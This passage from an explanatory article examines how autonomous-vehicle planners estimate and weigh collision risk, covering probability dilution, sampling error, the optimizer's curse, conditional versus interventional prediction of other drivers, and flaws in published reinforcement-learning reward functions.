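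The effect on decisions can be large. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 noisy predictions of a direct hit, with an error of 100 metres in each direction and a combined radius of 10 metres. In 2% of the predictions, the computed probability was below 1 in 10,000, so an operator using that threshold would have dismissed the danger. Anyone who took the threshold as the rate of missed collisions would have underestimated that rate by a factor of 200.

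In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman used records from three NASA missions to estimate how often the usual threshold would catch a direct hit a day in advance. The averages were 39%, 70% and 71%.

### The remedy and the Bayesian reply

Balch and colleagues recommend a different test, in which operators draw a region of uncertainty around each satellite and manoeuvre if the regions overlap. Worse data make the regions larger, which can only make a manoeuvre more likely.

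Carpenter and colleagues use a related significance test, in which they assume a collision and reject that assumption only if it would make the data very surprising. With a 1% threshold, the test misses about 1% of real collisions, however uncertain the tracking is, but it also raises false alarms. Morris and colleagues report that with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 on this test, NASA would make about eight times as many manoeuvres.

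A further problem is that a car may have no neutral option. If the regions overlap for both accelerating and stopping, the test rejects both, and the planner is stuck like the robot in the crowd.

Bayesians reply that a diluted probability may be correct, because most badly tracked objects do miss. The theorem concerns how often the method goes wrong when a collision is coming, whereas Bayesians ask how often a collision follows a given probability. If the prior (the assumptions made before seeing the data) matches reality, 2% of the cases rated at 2% end in a collision.

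Hejduk and colleagues similarly argue, on practical grounds, that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others, because moving a satellite has its own risks and needs positive evidence to justify it.

The weak point of this reply is the prior. The standard satellite calculation assumes that every relative position is equally likely. Morris and colleagues consider that reasonable as an expression of ignorance, but doubtful as a description of how often each position occurs. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) traces false confidence to the same assumption. Treating all positions as equally likely makes large distances more likely than small ones, because there is far more space far away than nearby.

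One proposed method calculates confidence in a collision from how measured distances vary around the true one. For a measured distance of 5 metres, an error of 2.5 metres and a combined radius of 2 metres, it gives 22%, compared with about 5% from the standard method. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, countered that the theorem applies to this method too. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) rejects that, because the method puts a lump of probability at exactly zero distance and the theorem assumes there are no lumps.

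The 22% isn't a probability of collision in the usual sense, so a planner can't simply multiply it by severity to get a risk. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2019) goes further and drops the requirement that belief in "collision" and belief in "no collision" add up to 100%. With poor data, both can then have little support. This describes ignorance better than a 2% probability does, but it doesn't produce a single figure for ranking manoeuvres.

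For cars, the strength of the Bayesian reply depends on the predictor. A truck approaching a junction will probably drive through the conflict zone. A predictor trained on recorded traffic can reflect that, unlike a generic bell curve that spreads probability over the pavement and nearby buildings.

### Which manoeuvre gains from dilution

Dilution favours the manoeuvre whose risk depends on the vehicle with the less certain position. At a junction, that can be accelerating, because its risk depends mainly on cross traffic, which may be distant and partly hidden. The risk of braking hard depends mainly on the car behind, which is often close and easy to track.

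Suppose the planner's best estimate is that accelerating leads to a direct hit by a truck, with a position error of 10 metres in each direction. The formula gives a 2% chance of a collision. If braking has a 3% chance of an equally severe rear impact, the planner accelerates. If the position error were 2 metres in each direction, the chance of a collision when accelerating would be 39%, and the planner would brake. It would also brake if the 10-metre error ran only along the truck's lane, because the chance would then be 16%.

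This is an inference from the formulas, not a result from a driving experiment. The opposite error is also possible. If dirt covers the rear sensors, dilution could lower the estimated risk from behind and make braking look safer than it is.

### Too few samples

A planner that estimates risk by Monte Carlo sampling can also make a different error, which is to miss a rare collision entirely. If the true probability of a collision is $p$, the chance that none of $N$ sampled futures contains one is $(1-p)^N$. With 100 futures, the planner estimates zero risk about 90% of the time for an option with a true probability of 0.1%, and about 61% of the time for one with 0.5%.

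If the planner samples the two options separately, it gives them equal risk estimates in about 58% of comparisons, ranks the more dangerous one as safer in about 6%, and orders them correctly in a little over a third. After a tie, the planner chooses by some other criterion, and if that criterion is progress, the car accelerates.

To separate the two options reliably, the difference between them should be at least two standard errors:

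$$0.005 - 0.001 \ge 2\sqrt{\frac{0.001 \times 0.999 + 0.005 \times 0.995}{N}}$$

The comparison requires about 1,500 sampled futures for each option, or about 1.5 million if both probabilities are a thousand times smaller. Testing both options against the same futures can reduce the noise in the comparison, but the estimate will still miss any collision that doesn't appear in the sample.

Rare-event methods need far fewer samples. Importance sampling, for example, draws dangerous futures more often than they occur, then gives each one less weight to compensate. Choosing the right way to draw them is hard when many things can vary at once.

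Splitting avoids that choice by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, applied it to two self-driving cars that move into the same middle lane from opposite sides. They drew six nested ellipses around each car, the smallest fitting tightly around it. A run reached the next level of danger when the two cars' ellipses of a given size touched. The method kept the runs that reached each level, copied them to restore the original number, and continued from there. Multiplying the fractions of runs that reached each level gives the collision probability. For example, if 9% of runs pass each of six levels, the probability is $0.09^6$, or about $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

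One of the cars could detect the other's lane change and turn back. The researchers varied how close the other car had to be for this to happen.

| Size of the area of awareness, relative to the car | Splitting | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

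The two methods agree where plain sampling finds any collisions. At lower risks, where it finds none, plain sampling gives the same answer for three designs whose risks differ by a factor of 14. Zaker and colleagues intend the method for the design stage, when engineers have time to run many simulations. A planner that must choose within a tenth of a second has time for far fewer.

### Choosing the lowest of many estimates

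Random errors in the risk estimates are a bigger problem when the planner has many options. Suppose several trajectories have the same true risk, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error that is zero on average. The lowest estimate will usually belong to a trajectory whose error was negative. On average, that estimate is too low by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

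If all hundred options have a true risk of 0.5% and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the lowest estimate will be about 0.25%. Choosing that option is no worse than choosing another, because they are all equally dangerous. But a planner with a risk limit of 0.3% would accept a trajectory that it should have refused.

The choice can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose stopping has a risk of 0.5%, which the planner estimates exactly, while accelerating has a true risk of 0.6% and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A single accelerating trajectory will appear safer than stopping 37% of the time. With ten such trajectories and independent errors, at least one will appear safer 99% of the time. A planner can therefore favour accelerating because it has generated more ways of doing it.

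Real errors are rarely independent. If the predictor puts the truck in the wrong place, the planner's estimates for all ten trajectories will be wrong in much the same way. If the errors were identical, comparing ten trajectories would be no worse than comparing one, and the figure would stay at 37%. The actual effect lies between these extremes, and it could be considerable for a planner like KAIST's, which scores 8,192 candidates.

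Each time the car replans, it has another chance to underestimate a risk. Underestimating the risk of accelerating is most serious just before the last point at which the car can stop, because replanning after that point can't correct the error.

Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. This requires the planner to know how noisy each estimate is.

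### Futures the predictor leaves out

More samples can't correct a predictor that never proposes the dangerous future. Suppose a car has a green light and the predictor assumes that cross traffic will stop at red. The planner estimates a risk of 0.0002 for accelerating and 0.0005 for stopping, which might surprise the driver behind. In reality, there is a 0.2% chance that a driver runs the red light. If the car accelerates, half of those cases lead to a crash with a severity of 0.8, which adds

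$$0.002 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.0008$$

to the risk. The true risk of accelerating is then about 0.001, twice that of stopping. Sampling a million futures from the same predictor would only give a more precise version of the wrong answer.

If the predictor omits a possible future with a probability of 0.2%, the estimated collision probability can be wrong by up to 0.2 percentage points. To compare options whose collision probabilities differ by 0.01 points, the planner would need a predictor that omits almost nothing relevant. This is very hard to achieve because driving data may contain very few examples of the behaviour in those omitted futures.

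Some planners also discard paths that the predictor did propose. The one in *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) sorts predicted paths into clusters and keeps one from each, based on how likely the path is and how likely it is to cause a collision. Keeping only the most dangerous paths would make the car too cautious, and keeping only the most likely ones would tend to remove the red-light runner. The planner still treats each cluster as a single path, so it could miss a collision with a driver who arrives half a second earlier than in that path.

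When a predictor leaves out some of the drivers at a junction, the error will often favour going, because most of those drivers could not hit a car that stays behind the line. The exception is the driver behind. If every prediction has that driver braking in time, stopping looks safer than it is.

### Harm after the planning horizon

A fixed planning horizon can cut off more of one manoeuvre than another. In the yellow-light example, the car that braked stopped after about 3.5 seconds. The car that accelerated cleared the junction after three seconds, but it was travelling at 20 metres per second and needed about 3.4 more seconds to react and stop. A four-second horizon therefore covers all of the braking manoeuvre but less than two-thirds of the accelerating one, including the time to react and stop.

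Suppose accelerating has a risk of 0.2% in the first four seconds and another 0.3% in the next three, while braking has 0.4% and then 0.02% over the same periods. Accelerating looks half as dangerous as braking if the estimate covers only the first four seconds, but it is more dangerous over all seven, at 0.5% compared with 0.42%.

A trajectory can have zero predicted risk and still end where a crash is unavoidable. For example, it could end with the car travelling at 20 metres per second, a stationary queue 25 metres ahead and no room to steer around it.

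Some risk models also give less weight to later harm within the horizon. *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) uses a constant "escape rate" to represent the chance that someone avoids the danger first. If that rate were 0.5 per second, a collision four seconds ahead would count about 14% as much as an immediate one. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) weights collisions similarly and stops the sum at a fixed horizon.

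People often avoid collisions that are several seconds away, so some discount for later risks makes sense. But a constant discount rate assumes that a collision is equally easy to avoid after every manoeuvre. A car that has sped up needs more room to stop, so its later risks should get a smaller discount.

The short horizon made staying still look safe for the car stopped in a live traffic lane. A longer horizon doesn't fully solve this, because the predictor's uncertainty keeps growing, and dilution can then make collisions further in the future look unlikely.

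### Checking the estimates against what happens

A risk estimate is calibrated if collisions follow 1% of the time when the planner predicts 1%. The estimate can be too low whether the predictor understates or overstates its uncertainty. In the earlier example with a predicted miss of 5 metres, suppose the true position error is 3.5 metres, so the correct collision probability is 5.9%. The estimate falls to 0.08% if an overconfident predictor reports an error of 1 metre, and to 1.8% if an underconfident one reports 10 metres. Adding uncertainty as a precaution can therefore make a dangerous manoeuvre look safer.

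*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) tests for this kind of error by comparing the planner's predicted collision probability at each time step with whether a collision occurred. It deliberately makes the uncertainty too large or too small, both for the vehicle's own position and for the predicted movement of other objects, and tests all four combinations. The planner doesn't correct the uncertainty it receives, so if a predictor is badly calibrated, its errors carry over into the risk estimate. The test covers only the next time step, because the planner carries out one command and then replans. Good calibration over that step wouldn't show that the risk estimate for a whole four-second crossing is right.

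To show with 95% confidence that whole manoeuvres rated at a 0.1% risk of collision are no more dangerous than that, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 of them without a collision. Large errors show up much sooner, as they did in 30 turns by the model cars from Toyota and MIT.

Engineers often measure a predictor's accuracy in an open-loop test, which compares its forecasts with recorded traffic. The usual score is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions, which can be low even if the predictor makes rare, large errors. Suppose one predictor is always wrong by 1 metre. Another is wrong by 0.5 metres in 99% of cases and by 20 metres in the remaining 1%, when a driver runs a red light. The second has the better average, about 0.7 metres, but it fails when accelerating is most dangerous.

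An open-loop test also can't show what would have happened if the ego vehicle had acted differently. The truck driver in the recording was responding to a car that waited. If the planner accelerates instead, the recording doesn't show whether the truck driver would slow down.

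## What happens when the planner counts on others to give way?

Accelerating in front of a truck is much safer if the truck driver slows down in response. Many research planners therefore use conditional prediction, which forecasts what others will do if the self-driving car follows a particular trajectory. This helps the car join dense traffic, but it can make pushing in look safer than it is.

### Why planners predict reactions

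An ordinary predictor gives the same forecast for the truck whether the self-driving car goes or waits. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) say in *INTERACT* that such forecasts make planners overcautious and, at worst, cause them to freeze like the robot in the crowd.

A planner that waits for a big enough gap to merge into a slow queue might wait forever. Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, simulated queues of cars 4.8 metres long with average gaps as small as 2.4 metres. Isele's planner moved towards a gap and checked whether the driver behind the gap made room. On average it merged in 14.4 seconds when the gaps averaged 2.4 metres, and in 4.5 seconds when they averaged 9.6 metres.

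Some of the simulated drivers made room for the merging car, some ignored it, and some sped up to block it. A few started to block it and then backed off.

### Two ways to predict a reaction

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, mostly from Waymo, trained a neural network to answer the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They used 19 million recorded scenes, equal to 18 years of continuous driving. For each scene, the training software picked one vehicle at random and, in 95% of cases, gave the network the path that vehicle went on to take. The network then predicted the paths of up to 20 vehicles for the next 15 seconds. A planner using the network would supply its own planned path instead of a recorded one.

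Knowing one vehicle's future reduced the average error in predicting another's position by about 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres. On a smaller public dataset, by a different measure, the improvement was only 0.8%. Some individual forecasts changed a lot. In one example, the model predicted that a car would probably cross an intersection, but when given a turning vehicle's future, it predicted that the car would yield to that vehicle.

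Tolstaya and colleagues also found that the network can't distinguish correlation from causation. When two cars in parallel lanes slowed down together because a traffic light had changed, the network used one car's braking to predict the other's, although neither had influenced the other.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that treats the other driver's response as something to plan for. It chooses the plan

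$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,\ u_R,\ u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the current situation, $u_R$ is a possible plan for the car, $R_R$ is the planner's score for the outcome, and $u_H^*$ is the driver's predicted response. The planner assumes that the driver will do whatever best suits the driver's own preferences, such as keeping up speed and avoiding a collision. The team used recorded driving in a simulator to estimate how much weight drivers give each preference.

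The planner produced several tactics that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and reversed slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Ten people then drove against it in a simple simulator. They slowed down, changed lanes and went first significantly more often when the planner was trying to make them, although they didn't respond exactly as the model predicted.

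That model calculates the driver's best response to the car's plan, making the questionable assumption that the driver knows the plan in advance. The team justified this by planning only a short way ahead, so that a driver could guess what the car was about to do.

The model also did badly on recorded traffic. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt it and fitted it separately to each of 3,279 lane changes on German motorways. They then tested each fitted model in the same situation it was fitted to, with perfect knowledge of what the surrounding vehicles would do.

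| Behaviour of the fitted model | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

The rebuilt model looked only a fifth of a second ahead, or about 6 metres at motorway speed, which may explain some of the collisions. Siebinga and colleagues tested only the driver model, so their results don't show how often a planner using it would crash. But a planner that relies on such a model could easily predict that a driver will make room when the driver has no intention to.

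### Seeing an action and imposing it

A model that fits recorded traffic very well can still wrongly predict how other drivers will respond to a new plan. Human drivers usually enter a gap after seeing signs that the other driver will let them in. So entering and yielding go together in the recordings partly because the yielding came first.

Suppose a made-up dataset contains 1,000 encounters in which a driver starts to pull out in front of another vehicle. In the first second, half of the other drivers ease off and half keep coming. The driver pulling out sees what the other driver does, then either accelerates or brakes.

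| Other driver in the first second | Encounters | Driver pulling out then accelerates | Other driver yields to the accelerating car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eases off | 500 | 450 | 441 (98%) |
| Keeps coming | 500 | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 461 (92%) |

A planner now asks what will happen if the ego vehicle pulls out and accelerates. A model trained on these encounters answers that the other driver will yield 92% of the time, because that is what happened in the 500 encounters where someone accelerated. In 450 of those, however, the other driver had already eased off. If the ego vehicle carries out its plan regardless, only half of the other drivers will have eased off, and the yielding rate is

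$$0.5 \times 98\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 69\%$$

In general, let $A$ be accelerating, $Y$ be yielding, and $s$ be what the other driver does in the first second. The two yielding rates are

$$P(Y \mid A) = \sum_s P(Y \mid A, s)\,P(s \mid A)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(A)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid A, s)\,P(s)$$

The first formula applies to someone who watches a car accelerate, and the second to someone who makes it accelerate. They differ only in the last term. In 90% of the cases where a car accelerated, the other driver had already eased off, but only 50% of all drivers ease off.

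The difference can reverse the planner's choice. Suppose 5% of the encounters in which the other driver doesn't yield end in a crash of severity 0.8. If the planner predicts a yielding rate of 92%, it calculates a risk of about 0.003 for accelerating. If the actual rate is 69%, the risk is about 0.012. When stopping has a risk of 0.005, the planner accelerates, although accelerating is about two and a half times as dangerous as stopping.

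Replanning can catch this error only if the other driver shows what they will do while the ego vehicle can still stop.

### A test for the error

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) identified this problem in conditional prediction in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*. They argue that a model like Waymo's describes how drivers would behave if they knew the ego vehicle's plan in advance, but real drivers only see what it has done so far. The planner should therefore use interventional prediction, which forecasts what others will do if the ego vehicle carries out the plan whatever happens.

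They demonstrated the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the automated car at 5. In the simulation, priority went to the car due to arrive sooner, which at first was the human-driven one. The automated car then accelerated at 5 metres per second squared until it reached 10 metres per second. If the human-driven car had kept its speed, the two would have reached the crossing point within about an eighth of a second of each other.

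The conditional forecast was that the human-driven car would always yield and the cars would never collide. When Tang and colleagues simulated the manoeuvre 10,000 times, the human-driven car sometimes failed to yield, and when it did yield, it often braked much later than forecast. The forecast was wrong because it came from a simulation in which both cars followed the priority rule. Under that rule, the automated car would normally speed up like this only if the other car had already slowed down.

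The team then looked for the same error in Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, using recorded traffic from the nuScenes dataset. They split the ego vehicle's next six seconds of movement into three two-second parts and measured how much each part helped the model predict where other vehicles would be at the two-second mark. The second and third parts should contribute nothing, because what the ego vehicle does later can't affect where another vehicle is at two seconds. The team also tested an altered model, blocking the connection that carried information about later movements to earlier predictions.

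| Part of the ego vehicle's future | Reduction in error, original model | Reduction in error, altered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.033 m | 0.016 m |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.012 m | 0.000 m |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.011 m | 0.000 m |

About 40% of the original model's improvement came from movements that hadn't happened yet. That share averaged only about 2 centimetres and varied widely between cases. Tang and colleagues point out that the bias would matter mainly in highly interactive situations, which are a small share of traffic. They didn't measure how many collisions it would cause.

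A model with this error can score better on standard accuracy tests. On one common score, which depends on the probability the model gives to the true path, the original model was 13.4% better than a version given no information about the ego vehicle's future, while the altered model was only 4.8% better. An engineer choosing by score would pick the faulty model, so the team proposes excluding from benchmarks any model that relies too much on later movements.

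Blocking that connection doesn't remove every misleading correlation. If the drivers in the table had waved each other through before the encounter began, and the cameras had missed it, the arithmetic would be the same and the altered model would still learn that pulling out makes others yield. A planner may also evaluate a manoeuvre that human drivers almost never attempt, for which the model has little data. Both Waymo's researchers and Tang's team suggest checking for unusual plans before trusting the forecast.

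### Newer planners

Distelzweig and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of Freiburg, use one of the solutions Tang's team suggested. Their predictor forecasts the movements of all the vehicles together in short steps. After each step, it replaces its forecast for the self-driving car with the car's planned movement, so the other vehicles respond only to what the car has already done.

To save time, the planner makes one forecast for each general intention, such as an early merge at a certain speed, and adjusts the trajectory without forecasting again. Distelzweig and colleagues assume that others react to the intention, not the exact trajectory. This seems reasonable for a lane change with plenty of room, but at a junction, arriving half a second later could decide whether the other driver yields. The planner set records on two simulated driving benchmarks, with the largest gains in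 interactive situations.

A better forecast improves the plan only if the planner uses it. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes a leading planner that did no better when it knew exactly how others would respond to its plan. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers altered the forecasts of other vehicles inside three driving models, either to create a conflict or to correct a mistake. The models' plans changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases, or just over 60% overall. A false forecast that someone will yield can therefore change what the car does.

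*CausalVAD* (2026) tries to remove misleading correlations throughout a driving model, from perception to planning. In an open-loop test, its collision rate was 75% lower than that of the model it was based on, but such a test can't show whether the model correctly predicts other drivers' reactions.

### The game of chicken

People also change their behaviour once they know how automated cars drive. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compares a street crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Even where pedestrians have priority, they usually let cars go first because the driver might be drunk or distracted. They have much less reason to wait for a car they know will stop.

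Suppose a pedestrian values crossing first at 1 and being hit at −10,000. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. A pedestrian can't be that sure of an unknown human driver. If automated cars with enough room to brake fail to stop less often than that threshold, stepping out in front of them is always worthwhile.

Carscoops' *PSA* describes a video from September 2026 in which a man hid behind a pole and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped, and it stopped again every time he tried to provoke it. A Jeep got stuck behind it and had to change lanes. The video shows that a person testing the car can also put the traffic behind it at risk, though one video doesn't show how common this is.

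Drivers could exploit cautious cars too. Millard-Ball suggests that automated cars might even cut in front of each other, relying on the other car to brake. If these habits spread, yielding rates learned from older traffic will be wrong. A predictor trained on how people treat human drivers may wrongly predict that people will yield to a robotaxi after they have learned that the robotaxi will yield first.

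A car that presses on makes its safety depend on someone else's braking. Suppose it pulls out 35 metres in front of a driver doing 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), who has to stop to avoid it. If the driver reacts in one second, they have to brake at about 4.6 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible. If they are looking at a phone and take two seconds to react, they have to brake at about 13.4, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. Neither that driver nor the one behind them agreed to take this risk.

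### How assertive should the car be?

Some assertiveness seems necessary, because a car that always yields may block the road and frustrate the drivers behind it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) argues that plans which influence other drivers are more efficient and, in many settings, safer. The evidence comes mainly from simulators, where a misjudged merge can't injure anyone. In one of Sadigh's examples, the car abandons a merge if it senses that the other driver is distracted. This avoids the problem of drivers looking at their phones, provided the car can detect the distraction.

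Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) asked 21 people to change lanes in a simulator while an automated car tried to move into their lane. They tested six settings for how heavily the car weighted its own progress relative to the other driver's. Both cars merged faster when the setting balanced the two, so the most assertive car isn't necessarily the fastest.

A car can also test another driver's reaction before committing to a maneuver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that makes the car inch forward at an intersection to find out whether the other driver will let it through. If the driver slows down, the planner no longer has to rely on past traffic to predict whether they will yield. Inching forward still puts some pressure on the other driver, but at low speed the car can usually stop again.

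In Isele, the merging car may act in the hope that a driver will yield, but only if it can still slow down and return to its lane when the driver doesn't. The planner rejects a more aggressive move that would end in a collision if the driver failed to brake, even if the driver will probably brake. At a junction, this rule would let a car creep towards the conflict zone, but not accelerate past the last point where it could stop and rely on a truck driver to slow down.

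The protection covers only the reactions the planner considers. In Isele's simulations, the planner checked what would happen if the other driver braked or carried on as before, but not if they sped up, which some of the simulated drivers did to block the car.

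## What exactly is being minimised, and whose harm counts?

A planner with perfect forecasts can still choose a dangerous manoeuvre if it minimises the wrong quantity. Most planners minimise a weighted sum of risk, delay and discomfort, and the weights determine how much risk the car will take to save a second. The designers must also decide whose injuries count towards the risk.

### An exchange rate between crashes and delay

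Suppose a crash costs $C$ points and each second of delay costs $c$ points. Going now has a crash probability of $p$, while waiting $w$ seconds removes the risk. The two options cost the same when

$$p = \frac{c\,w}{C}$$

The planner goes if the probability is below that threshold and waits if it is above. Any planner that adds these costs together has such an exchange rate, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

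*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examines how published research on reinforcement learning weighs outcomes such as crashes and delays against each other. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to earn as many points as possible. The reward function, which sets the points, is a cost function with the sign reversed. For example, Isele and colleagues used a reward function for crossing junctions with a blocked view in which the car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a crash and gains 1 for getting across.

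Let the crossing take $t$ seconds, and assume that any crash happens at the end. Delay costs 0.05 points per second, so the expected scores are

$$\text{go now: } (1-p) - 10p - 0.05t \qquad \text{wait: } 1 - 0.05(t + w)$$

A crash lowers the score by 11 points in all, because the car also loses the point it would have earned for getting across. That is as much as 220 seconds of delay. Going and waiting score equally when $11p = 0.05w$, or $p \approx 0.0045w$, where $p$ is the probability of a crash and $w$ is the wait in seconds. To avoid a ten-second wait, the planner would accept a crash probability of up to 4.5%, or about one crash in 22 crossings.

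The software also discounted future points by 1% per step, which raises the acceptable crash probability to avoid a ten-second wait to about 7%.

Another function in the survey, from a planner called LeTS-Drive, penalises crashes much more heavily and includes comfort. It adds 1 penalty point for each second of driving, 1 more for each second of accelerating or braking, and $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ for a crash at speed $v$. At 5 metres per second, a crash adds 25,500 points. If waiting means ten seconds of delay and two seconds of speed changes, it adds 12 points, so the planner goes if the crash probability is below about 0.05%, roughly a hundredth of the first function's threshold. Comfort accounts for 2 of the 12 points, so including it slightly raises the crash risk at which the planner goes instead of braking.

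Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent the weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a ten-second wait costs about 5.6 cents. Going immediately would then be worthwhile only if the chance of killing someone were below about 1 in 200 million, before counting injuries and damage.

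### Eight checks on published reward functions

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began and some from respected automated-driving venues. They picked ten arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward function is faulty, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

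| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a style of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely showed it was safe |
| Preference order | A worse trip scoring higher than a better one | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | All 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns points | No catastrophic cases |
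| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the function ignores | All 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Counting the same outcome twice | No count given |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the points until the car drives acceptably | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details in the paper | 9 of 10 |

The second and third checks cover nine functions because crashes were impossible in the tenth paper's task.

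For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Most of the functions scored the crash higher because the car had already earned points for progress. The researchers read one function, from the driving simulator CARLA, as giving the car 1 point per metre and deducting only 0.00002 points for total crash damage, the equivalent of 0.02 millimetres of progress. The car lost more points indirectly, because after a crash it could earn nothing for the rest of the route.

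The risk-tolerance check adds a successful trip and finds the success rate $q$ at which driving scores the same as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = q\,G(\text{success}) + (1 - q)\,G(\text{crash})$$

For the junction function, $G$ is −1 for staying put until the 20-second time limit, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash. This gives $q = 9.1/10.9$, or 83.5%. A car that crashed on one crossing in six would score about as well as one that never moved. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

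LeTS-Drive had the strictest function, with a threshold of one crash every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that even at this threshold, a car would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. This implies that the drunk teenager would drive about 2,000 kilometres per crash. A sober one would drive roughly 75,000, because the estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37.

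The comparison is rough because the human figures cover crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count any contact, and one of the nine functions was for a racing game. A low crash penalty doesn't necessarily produce a car that crashes that often, either, because the car still scores more by arriving safely, all else being equal. The low penalty matters when driving more safely takes longer, as when a car must choose between going and waiting.

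Researchers have a practical reason for keeping the crash penalty low. An untrained driving policy that loses thousands of points for each crash may learn never to move the car. Knox and colleagues propose starting training with a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the policy improves.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, take harm partly out of the reward. Their planner, EthicAR, earns 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A separate cost measures risk, and training aims to keep its expected total below a cap $\eta$:

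$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[ J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the driving policy, $J$ is its expected reward and $D$ is its expected total risk. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how many reward points are subtracted for each unit of risk. It rises during training while the policy's risk exceeds the cap and falls while the risk is below it. The designers therefore choose how much risk to allow, and training determines $\lambda$.

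The reward alone can still fail the preference check. A parked car scores zero, so a trip that ends by hitting another vehicle scores higher if the car has already earned more than 10 points for speed and progress. Only the cap can rule out such a policy, but because it limits average risk, it doesn't guarantee that any particular manoeuvre is safe.

### Whose risk the planner counts

In an invented example, a cyclist is about to cross a self-driving car's path while another car follows close behind. Accelerating has a 0.1% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.9 to the cyclist and 0.02 to the self-driving car's occupant. Braking has a 0.8% chance of the car being hit from behind, with a harm of 0.05 to each car's occupant.

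| Manoeuvre | Risk to occupant | Risk to cyclist | Risk to driver behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.00092 |
| Brake | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |

A planner that counts only its occupant accelerates, because braking is 20 times as risky for that person. A planner that counts everyone brakes.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested this kind of difference in their February 2026 study of collective risk. Their planner minimised deviations from a planned route and speed, plus one of three measures of risk. The egoistic measure covered risk from the self-driving car's point of view, the altruistic measure from the other vehicles' points of view, and the collective measure averaged the two. The team simulated 547 scenarios at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 from recorded traffic on a US highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic measure and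 three times with each of the others, varying how uncertain other drivers were about the self-driving car's movements.

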